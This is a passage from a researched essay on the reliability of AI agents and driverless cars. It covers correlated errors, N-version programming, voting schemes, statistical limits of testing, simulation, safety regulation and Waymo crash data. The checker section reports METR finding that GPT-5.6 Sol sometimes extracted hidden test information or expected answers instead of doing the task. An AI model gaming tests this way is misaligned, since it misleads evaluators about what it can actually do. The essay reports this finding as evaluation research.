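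METR's data suggest that tasks do differ in this way. METR reports that among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves cannot distinguish the two explanations, but repeated runs of the same task might. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a comparable two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, both runs succeed less often than the single longer run, because each has to get through the risky first hour. Zhao found no clear sign of a falling rate in any model. In METR's older data, the five strongest models showed signs of a rising rate, which compounding errors would produce. In the newer data, that result disappears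 when the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed on.

These results depend on several assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, such as that long tasks are no harder per hour than short ones. The paper is also a preprint by a single author, who had AI assistants do much of the mathematics and programming. It gives good reason to doubt that agents become safer the longer they run, but does not show that they become less safe.

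### Two channels with a shared cause

Engineers have long built reliable machines from less reliable parts by duplicating those parts. If two channels fail independently, each with a probability of one in 10,000 per hour, the probability that both fail in the same hour is one in 100 million.

As with the planner and its checker, a shared cause spoils this calculation. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure. If q is each channel's probability of failing in an hour and c is the share of its failures that have a common cause, then

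probability that both fail ≈ c × q + ((1 − c) × q)²

With q = 0.0001 and c = 1%, the probability that both channels fail is about one in a million, and common causes account for 99% of it. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, because a common cause would disable it too. To get most of the benefit of independent channels, the engineers would have to keep c well below one in 10,000.

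Office software has the same problem. According to a guest post in VentureBeat, when an AI agent works through a chain of services, most of its failures will come from outages in services that many steps share, such as the login system.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Hardware channels can at least wear out at different times, but two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. In the 1970s, computer scientists therefore proposed having separate teams each write a version of the program and combining the outputs by vote. This method, called N-version programming, assumes that people who work separately make different mistakes.

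Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more and compared its outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

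Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 of the test cases, at least two programs failed. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened on about 126 test cases if their failures had been independent. On two test cases, eight programs failed.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. These mistakes came from difficulties in the problem, so having programmers at different universities did not prevent them.

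Redundancy still helped a great deal. By the paper's counts, the average program failed on about 700 cases in a million. If three programs picked at random had voted, at least two would have been wrong on about 37. That is a 19-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small application, and that their result does not make N-version programming useless. The method had critics and defenders for years, and the two later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions cheap, so the method may now return. But there is even less reason to assume that versions from one language model are independent than there was for versions from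 27 students.

### Do separately trained networks err together?

Neural networks are a greater concern than the students were, because developers often train them on the same data with the same wrong labels. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared which pictures image classifiers and people got wrong. Networks with quite different designs failed on the same pictures much more often than chance would produce given their error rates. A network and a person failed on the same pictures only slightly more often than chance, which suggests that a person is a more independent check on a network than another network is.

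Language models show the same pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one widely used leaderboard. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. If that holds elsewhere, voting among models may help less as the models improve.

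Engineers can reduce the overlap by giving networks different training data, different inputs or different tasks. Retraining a network with new random numbers changes much less, as the earlier comparison of 50 copies on ordinary photographs suggests. But it still exposes cases where the copies disagree.

### Cameras in one channel, radar and lidar in the other

Mobileye gives the channels different sensors. In its design, called True Redundancy, one subsystem perceives the road with cameras alone and another with only radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each has to detect everything the car might hit. Glare that blinds a camera does not affect radar, and lidar can measure the distance to an object that no network has learned to recognize. If the two subsystems fail for different reasons, each can be far less reliable than the whole system has to be.

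The case is good for hazards that affect only one sensor. But heavy rain and dirt can impair both, and so can a gap in the training data, for example if neither subsystem has learned from overturned lorries. Some functions also have no second channel. Radar and lidar can't tell a red traffic light from a green one, and a planning mistake can make the car turn into oncoming traffic however many sensors it has.

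The subsystems can also disagree. If the car brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but reacts to the false alarms of both. If each raises a false alarm every 100 hours, the car brakes needlessly about every 50 hours, which can cause a rear-end collision. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla relies on cameras, has argued that extra sensors make a car less safe for this reason. That goes too far, since a car can weigh the two reports instead of braking for either one, though it then loses part of the protection against misses.

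The system's error rate depends on how often one subsystem misses the same cases as the other. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently when failure rates are very low. The same reasoning applies to separately trained networks.

### Abstaining when unsure

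A model can also lower its error rate by giving no answer when its confidence is low. Suppose the traffic-light model is right 99.9% of the time, and nine in ten of its errors are among the 1% of images on which it is least confident. If the car ignores those images and waits a tenth of a second for the next one, the model's accuracy on the rest rises to about 99.99%.

How confident the model should be depends on what the two alternatives cost:

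minimum confidence = 1 − (cost of abstaining ÷ cost of an error)

If running a red light is 10,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should drive on only when the model assigns at least a 99.99% probability to the light being green. So that probability has to be accurate to within a fraction of 0.01 percentage points, which is about as demanding as the original requirement.

Engineers can adjust a classifier's confidence to match its observed accuracy on familiar images, but they can't do this for images unlike any they have. A classifier learns boundaries between categories, and its confidence mostly reflects how far an input is from the nearest boundary. If a strange object is far from every boundary as well as every training example, the model gives a nearly certain answer that may well be wrong. Abstention therefore works best on blurred versions of familiar things and worst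 in the long tail.

It also requires something safe to do instead. A car in a quiet street can stop safely, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway or an aircraft about to land cannot.

### Handing over to a person

Many systems abstain by passing the decision to a human. This works well when the decision can wait, as with a doubtful mammogram, but a driver has only seconds. The United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins an emergency stop. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels about 360 metres in that time, and it has to handle whatever made it call for help on its own. A driver can take over before roadworks that the car knows about, but not in time to avoid a mattress falling off the lorry in front.

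If the driver is supposed to watch the road all the time, inattention like that behind the Tesla and Uber deaths can cancel all the gain from better software. Suppose, for illustration, that a car makes a dangerous mistake every ten hours and its driver catches 99% of these mistakes, so one gets through every 1,000 hours. If the manufacturer then cuts the mistakes to one every 100 hours, but the driver grows bored and catches only 90%, one still gets through every 1,000 hours. Drivers who rarely drive also lose practice, and they have to take over in the situations that are too hard for the software.

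Robotaxi companies have remote staff who advise a car after it has slowed or stopped, which removes most of the time pressure. The car still has to detect that it needs advice, so any handover the software initiates is only as reliable as the software's confidence estimate.

### Exact checkers

When outputs are much easier to check than to produce, an unreliable model can be part of a very reliable system. A proof checker such as Lean, for example, tests every line of a mathematical proof against fixed rules of logic. If a language model writes a valid proof in only 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, 459 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one valid proof. The failed attempts use some computing time, but a false proof gets through only if the checker has a fault.

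The checker guarantees only what someone has written down. If a mathematician states the theorem wrongly, the program will accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Ordinary software tests are weaker checkers because they cover only some cases, and a model can pass them without doing the job. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answer instead of solving the task. The Decoder reports that the model's 50% horizon is either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores such cheating.

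Driving has no complete set of rules to check against, but engineers can write down some of them. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye published in 2017. One of its rules sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

distance = v × r + ½ × a × r² + (v + a × r)² ÷ (2 × b) − w² ÷ (2 × B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind, w is the speed of the car in front, and r is the reaction time. The car behind may accelerate at up to a while it reacts, and then brakes at b or more. The car in front brakes at no more than B. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), with r = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is about 40 metres. The checker rejects any path from a learned planner that brings the car closer than this distance.

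As long as its assumptions hold, the rule provably prevents the car from running into the one in front, whatever the planner proposes. One assumption is that the car in front needs at least 25 metres to stop. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, the gap is 25 metres too short. Engineers can choose more cautious values, but then the car leaves such large gaps that other drivers keep cutting in.

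A more basic limit is that RSS gets its speeds and distances from the perception system, which is itself a learned model. If that system misses a motorcycle, RSS has no distance to check. RSS can therefore make up for a bad planner, but most of the required nines must then come from perception, where nobody has an exact rule for what counts as a pedestrian.

### A million steps without an error

The most striking success of error correction so far is on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move spoils it. Language models usually fail beyond five or six disks when they try to write out the whole solution in one go.

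Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved it with GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, by asking for one move at a time. Each request contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system asked repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, then

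probability that the right answer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

For a model that errs once in 1,000 moves, a lead of one vote leaves the error rate unchanged, and a perfect solution has almost no chance. A lead of two cuts the error rate to one in a million, which gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution. A lead of three cuts it to one in a billion and raises the chance to 99.9%. In general, a lead of k votes multiplies the number of nines in the per-move accuracy by k. A lead of three takes only about three requests per move, and the necessary lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and their system made every move correctly.

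Voting requires small steps, because two attempts at a long stretch of moves will rarely match from start to finish. By the paper's formula, asking a model with the same error rate for 10,000 moves at a time would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

The formula also assumes that wrong answers are independent, and the paper's evidence for this is weaker. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. But it makes so few errors that we would expect less than one repeat even if the runs shared a few percent of their errors, so the test can't rule out a small overlap. In the full solution, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had been more likely to choose a wrong move than the right one in even one position, extra votes would only have confirmed the mistake.

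Meyerson and colleagues reduced the overlap by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, a simple kind of abstention. They limited length because the error rate jumped to about 10% in answers longer than about 700 tokens. This method does not rely on the model's own estimate of its confidence, so it is useful for other tasks too.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) cites the result as support for its general theory that splitting a task and cross-checking the pieces can keep errors from building up. But the puzzle is an exceptionally favourable case, as a comparison with driving shows.

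| What makes correction cheap | Tower of Hanoi | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps with a known strategy | One move each, with the strategy in the request | No complete strategy to write down |
| Answers that a program can compare exactly | One right move | Many acceptable paths |
| A complete and exact input | The position of every disk | Noisy images with hidden objects |
| Different errors on each attempt | Mostly | Often the same error on the same image |
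| Time to try again before acting | Unlimited | A fraction of a second |

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, and that they tested whether a model can carry out a plan, not whether it can make one. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, they had the models split up the task themselves, and call the results promising. It is not yet known whether most important work can be split this way. METR leaves out tasks that are easy to divide into independent pieces. A typical long task in its collection is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that nobody could have listed in advance.

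## Showing that errors are rare enough

Anyone can replay the million-move Tower of Hanoi solution and confirm that it contains no errors. A driverless car can't be checked this way, because nobody can list in advance every situation it will face. Its makers can only observe it in a sample of situations and infer how it will do in others. So a car could already be safe enough without anyone being able to show it, which is the argument's sixth premise.

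Some complex software is very reliable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) mentions the Bell telephone switches in the US, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by running many copies for years, and it is much harder to know this before the first copy goes into service.

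### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−np) when p is small. If np is 3, this probability is 5%. A model with a failure rate of 3/n or more therefore has at most a 5% chance of a perfect score. Statisticians turn this round into a rule:

no failures in n trials → failure rate below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence

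The 95% is how often the test rejects a model that is slightly too unreliable, not the probability that a model that passes is reliable enough. If a company tests 100 models that are all slightly too unreliable, about five of them will pass.

A model that makes no errors on 10,000 test images may still have an error rate of up to 0.03%, or one in about 3,300. To show that it errs less than once in 90,000 decisions, as the imaginary fleet of 10,000 cars requires, it would need a perfect score on 270,000 images. With n test images, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/n if the model makes no errors, 4.7/n if it makes one, and 6.3/n if it makes two.

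A company could afford 270,000 carefully labelled images, but the target of one error in 90,000 is partly a guess. Deaths per mile are a more reliable measure, although deaths are far rarer than wrong decisions.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to be driven to show that they are safe. It compared them with American drivers in 2013, whose rates per 100 million miles were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes.

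| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it really is 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

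The first row uses the rule of three. The second uses the fact that a count of x random events typically varies by about √x. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a company must observe about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The third row allows a 20% chance that the test misses a real improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion.

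The smallest figure, 275 million miles, is also the least realistic because the car must cover that distance without a death. A car as safe as the average driver has only a 5% chance of doing so, and a car twice as safe has a 22% chance, so most cars that are safe enough would still fail the test.

A large safety improvement takes far fewer miles to prove than a small one. If driverless cars reduce deaths by only 5%, Kalra and Paddock calculate that proving it would take 215 billion miles. If they halve deaths, the same formula gives about 1.1 billion miles, which the imaginary fleet would drive in a little over two years.

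The software researcher Derek Jones called the RAND calculation "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. He noted that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list exchange, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use in the first place, not whether cars already in mass use had proved safe. American aviation regulators know that most large airliners have had few accidents, but when they certify a new type they must judge whether it will be one of the rare bad ones. Jones is right that a large fleet would settle the matter fairly quickly, but passengers and pedestrians would bear the risk in the meantime.

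### The limits of testing software

For the aircraft limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of flight without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers whether engineers could avoid such a long test by fixing bugs one at a time, measuring how much less often the program fails after each repair, and extrapolating the trend. In one of the experiments the paper reanalyses, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the rate about fourfold. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would bring the program to one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. But the last bugs would show up so rarely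 that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in the testing of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. This is close to a learning curve with α = 0.5. The reason is also similar, since testing first reveals the faults that cause failures most often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

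They also worked out what a person with no prior opinion should believe after a perfect test:

probability of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the number of hours the program has run without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of a million more is about 0.1%. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, this person would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing.

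Faster testing can help with some tasks. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing to show the same level of reliability that a system with ten inputs a second would need over a million years to show. Software that reads mammograms is much more like the system with one input a day. A computer can run it on years' worth of stored images in a short time, provided someone knows the right answers. Driving involves many decisions a second, so it is like the system with ten inputs a second.

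Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but question whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the program that judges the answers. The lowest failure rate that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on what evidence they can gather about it, so Littlewood and Strigini also reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that no software can be shown to fail less often than once in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. A simple shutdown program for a reactor may be small enough to analyse completely, but a driving network is too large for that.

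### Retraining and new roads

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same during the test. Companies retrain their driving models often, and retraining can change every number in a network, so each version is in principle a new system. Changes are risky even in ordinary software, where engineers can see which lines they have changed. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the repair can make the program.

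Suppose the imaginary fleet gets a new model every month, and the count of miles restarts with each update. If the fleet drives about 42 million miles in a month and nobody dies, the rule of three shows only that the current model causes fewer than about seven deaths per 100 million miles. That limit is more than six times the American rate.

A car's surroundings also change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) points out that the car's past record becomes less relevant when it moves to another city, or even when the season changes in the same city.

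Starting from zero each time is too strict, though, because the new model usually shares most of its training data with the old one. The old model's record is therefore some evidence of the new model's error rate, but it is hard to say how much.

### Carrying evidence over from earlier versions

Bayesian statistics combines an earlier opinion, called a prior, with new evidence. Suppose the old model caused 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles. Engineers think there is a 90% chance that the new model is equally good and a 10% chance that it is ten times worse. It then drives 50 million miles without a death. A good model would do this 78% of the time and a bad one 8% of the time, so the engineers should now be almost 99% sure that the model is good. Someone who started at 50% would be about 90% sure, and would need roughly another 50 million miles without a death to become as sure as the engineers.

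The result depends on how bad the engineers feared the new model might be. If the alternative is a model only twice as bad as the old one, the same 50 million miles raise their confidence from 90% to just 92%. An engineer could therefore make the evidence look strong by considering only alternatives that are easy to rule out.

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to prevent this. Engineers state only the few beliefs they can justify, such as "90% sure that the rate is below one death per 100 million miles". Of all the priors that fit these beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied it to driverless cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extended it to a new version of the system or a new environment,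 using a joint prior over the failure rates before and after the change.

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), this could make the necessary testing feasible for a car in which engineers already have high confidence. But they need grounds for that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose projects have always met their target. After n successes, and with no other information, the chance that the next project will also meet its target is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so ten successes leave about an 8% chance of failure. Strigini, who worked on the conservative method, still says that strong claims are hard to prove and that confidence after a test depends heavily on confidence before it.

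### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Crashes are over 100 times as common as deaths, so a company can measure the crash rate much sooner. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016) proposed this measure in response to the RAND report. Bishop argued that driverless cars will still have seat belts and air bags, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. By his reading of RAND's graph, 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could provide the evidence in one year.

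They would have to do so without a single crash. Google's test cars had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles up to 2015, most of them too minor to report to the authorities. Comparing crash rates is also hard because people often don't report small crashes. By one estimate that Kalra and Paddock use, the true human rate is 382 crashes per 100 million miles, about twice the reported rate. A company that records every minor crash could look worse than human drivers just because its records are more complete.

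The bigger assumption is that the share of crashes that are fatal stays the same. American drivers cause about one death per 174 reported crashes. Suppose a driverless fleet has half as many crashes, mainly because it avoids bumps in car parks, but occasionally hits an overturned lorry at full speed. If one in 80 of its crashes is fatal, it causes 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles and is more dangerous than human drivers. Injuries and crashes that set off an air bag should track deaths more closely than scrapes do, but it takes longer to record enough of them.

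Near misses are even more common, but counting them requires deciding what qualifies as one. Bai and colleagues note that existing measures of how close a situation is to disaster tend to raise too many alarms or fail to detect dangerous events.

### Making danger common in simulation

Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones, so simply moving the test into a computer wastes nearly all of the computing time. Importance sampling makes dangerous encounters common and then corrects for having done so:

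estimated crashes per mile = (1 ÷ simulated miles) × sum over all simulated crashes of (real frequency ÷ simulated frequency)

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once per million miles, and the driverless car crashes in 1% of these encounters, or once per 100 million miles. If a simulator produces a dangerous cut-in every mile, 10,000 simulated miles contain about 100 crashes. Each counts as a millionth of a crash, because dangerous cut-ins are a million times rarer on real roads. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.000001 ÷ 10,000, or one per 100 million miles, which matches the real rate. An ordinary simulation would need ten billion miles to produce 100 crashes.

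Realistic traffic involves many road users who influence one another, which makes it hard to choose which encounters to produce. Feng, Liu and colleagues addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) by using reinforcement learning to train the surrounding cars to make dangerous moves at the moments that matter most. They removed uneventful moments from the training data. They tested a real automated car on closed tracks with simulated traffic around it, and reported that the evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At those speeds, RAND's 11 billion miles would fall to between 110,000 and 11 million.

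This assumes that the simulated drivers behave like real ones, and that the real frequency of each dangerous move is known. If cut-ins are twice as common as the simulator's designers think, the true crash rate from cut-ins is twice the estimate. Measuring a frequency of once per million miles to within 20% requires recording about 96 million miles of traffic. Cars driven by people can make these recordings, so no passengers have to ride in an unproven car. Liu and Feng warn that errors in modelling other drivers' behaviour make simulation results differ from reality. They also warn that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables in a scene.

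### A failure the simulation never shows

Suppose the same car has a second weakness. Once every ten million miles, a mattress falls off a lorry in front of the car, and half the time the car hits it and crashes. That adds five crashes per 100 million miles.

| | Real crashes per 100 million miles | Simulated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-in | 1 | 1 |
| Mattress on the road | 5 | 0, because the simulator has no mattresses |
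| Total | 6 | 1 |

With 100 simulated crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 crashes per 100 million miles, far below the true value of six. Running the simulation 100 times longer would only narrow the interval around the wrong value, and nothing in the results would look suspicious.

A similar mistake can occur even when the simulator contains the failure. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a simple case. Suppose gusts of wind follow a bell curve, and a car leaves its lane if a gust is stronger than four standard deviations from the left or three from the right. The car will leave its lane in about one in 720 gusts, nearly all of them from the right. If engineers know only about the danger from the left, and centre the simulated gusts on four standard deviations from that side, a dangerous gust from the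 right will come up about once in 800 billion runs. Their estimate will be about one in 32,000, which is 44 times too low, and the usual measure of statistical error won't reveal the problem.

Arief and colleagues address this by training a classifier to mark out every condition that might cause a failure, erring on the side of including too much. The result is an upper limit on the failure rate instead of an estimate that may be too low. The guarantee depends on assumptions, such as one about the shape of the dangerous region, that may not hold in real traffic. It also covers only what the simulator can produce, so it would still leave out the mattress.

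### Searching for failures

A company can also look for scenes in which the car fails instead of measuring a failure rate, as Mobileye's Meteor does for training. In one method, adaptive stress testing, a search program changes a scene step by step until the simulated car crashes. Other tests use a fixed list of scenes from crash records, but Arief and colleagues point out that those records contain only the crashes that human drivers have had.

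Searching for failures can show that a car is unsafe, but not that it is safe. If the search finds that the car always hits a fallen motorcyclist, and such scenes occur once per 100 million miles, then the car crashes at least once per 100 million miles on average. If the search finds nothing, the car may be very good or the search may be bad. A useful check is to plant known faults in a copy of the software and count how many the search finds, although unknown faults may be harder to find.

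### Safety cases

None of these methods is sufficient alone, so safety engineers combine them in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim might be that a self-driving car causes fewer deaths per mile than human drivers in a particular city. Engineers break this into smaller claims that would together make it true, for example that the designers have identified the important hazards, that the car detects pedestrians in the dark, and that remote staff can stop the fleet if something goes wrong. They support each smaller claim with evidence such as simulations, track tests, road miles or a mathematical proof. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers state their claims explicitly, since no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

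A good safety case makes it easier to find the weak point in an argument. For the mattress, a reviewer could ask why the designers think their list of hazards is complete, and the designers might answer with a Good-Turing estimate from their fleet's recordings. But writing the argument down doesn't supply missing evidence. Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993 that engineers usually combined different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly, and that even a rigorous combination would fall far short of the highest targets. A developer also has an interest in finding its own product safe, so a safety case is worth much more if an independent reviewer can reject it.

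### What the rules require

IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its top safety level, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini write that under DO-178B, an earlier standard for aircraft software, regulators demand a very low failure probability but accept a different and insufficient kind of evidence, because nobody can prove that the software meets the requirement. Defenders of DO-178B have cited the impossibility of such proof as a reason to keep the standard.

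Rules for driverless cars increasingly rely on safety cases or similar documents. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, is organised around a safety case. ISO 34502 describes how to test a car scenario by scenario. Under the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems, a manufacturer must set a limit on the remaining risk and justify it to the approval authority. A footnote suggests one death per ten million hours of operation, about three times stricter than the American average, but allows other measures. By the rule of three, showing on the road that cars meet this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars running day and night. The authority therefore has to rely largely on audits, simulations and shorter tests.

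Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is stricter than matching the average driver, but it sets no numerical threshold. American federal law does not require approval before a driverless car goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that the car meets vehicle safety standards, which don't test how well it drives, and some states, including California, issue their own permits. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, which means that much of the American evidence is collected after the cars are in use.

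Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot programmes and rules that change as evidence accumulates. Suppose a regulator first permits only 100 cars, which together drive five million miles a year. If they are ten times as deadly as human drivers, they will cause about one death every two years. If they also crash ten times as often, they will have about 95 crashes in the first year, where human drivers would have nine or ten, and the regulator can withdraw the permit within months. A small fleet can therefore reveal a very dangerous car while limiting the harm it does. It cannot show whether a car is slightly safer or slightly more dangerous than a human driver, and a car whose crashes are few but unusually deadly could go unnoticed until the fleet is much larger.

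## What driverless cars show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is enough to measure how often they injure people, so driving can now serve as a test of the argument that supervised learning struggles with tasks that require near-perfect accuracy.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

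On its safety page, Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The comparison includes crashes that were the other driver's fault. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
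| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |

Assuming 100 decisions a mile, about one Waymo decision in nine billion ended in a serious injury or a death. For human drivers in the same places, the figure would be one in 470 million. By the kind of measure Vance used, a car that uses many learned models now does better than human drivers. Waymo's count of three is small, and chance could have produced it even if the true average over this distance were about nine. But nine would still be 85% fewer than the 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

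Much depends on the human figures, which Waymo's researchers build in four steps.

1. They take police crash records and traffic counts for the counties where Waymo operates, and leave out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second figure is the right one to compare with a Waymo car.
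3. They raise the figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of these never reach the police.
4. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes.

Without the third step, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows of the table have no such correction, so they may understate Waymo's advantage if people also fail to report some serious crashes.

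The reduction varies between cities mainly because the human crash rate does. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Its own cars had 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, reductions of 90% and 71%. Waymo's cars therefore look much better in San Francisco, although they had slightly more injury crashes per mile there.

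### The insurers' study

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied the crash reports that companies had to file with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. These reports include incidents that hardly any ordinary driver would report, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park.

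Waymo adjusts for this difference by adding unreported crashes to the human side. Teoh and colleagues instead removed trivial crashes from the driverless side. They read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. After discarding duplicates, incidents on private land and cases where a human was driving, they had 736 crashes from all companies. They judged that 159 of these might have merited a police report, including 64 in which the vehicle was a Waymo car with no driver.

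| | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| All four, crashes with injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in this period, and the 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The Austin figure, which the institute rounds to 4% in its press release, is based on two crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

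The two studies agree closely on injuries, at 81% and 82%, although their rates are very different. Waymo's rate for human drivers is two and a half times the institute's, and its rate for its own cars is higher by roughly the same factor. Because the two methods correct for reporting in opposite ways, neither correction alone is likely to produce the result. However, the studies are not fully independent, because Teoh and colleagues took the mileage and the crash descriptions from Waymo. Judging what a reasonable person would report is also subjective.

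### Deaths, empty cars and other limits

Neither study can show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. At the rate in the insurers' study, human drivers would be involved in about one fatal crash over 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none means little. Waymo says it still has not driven enough miles to report deaths separately.

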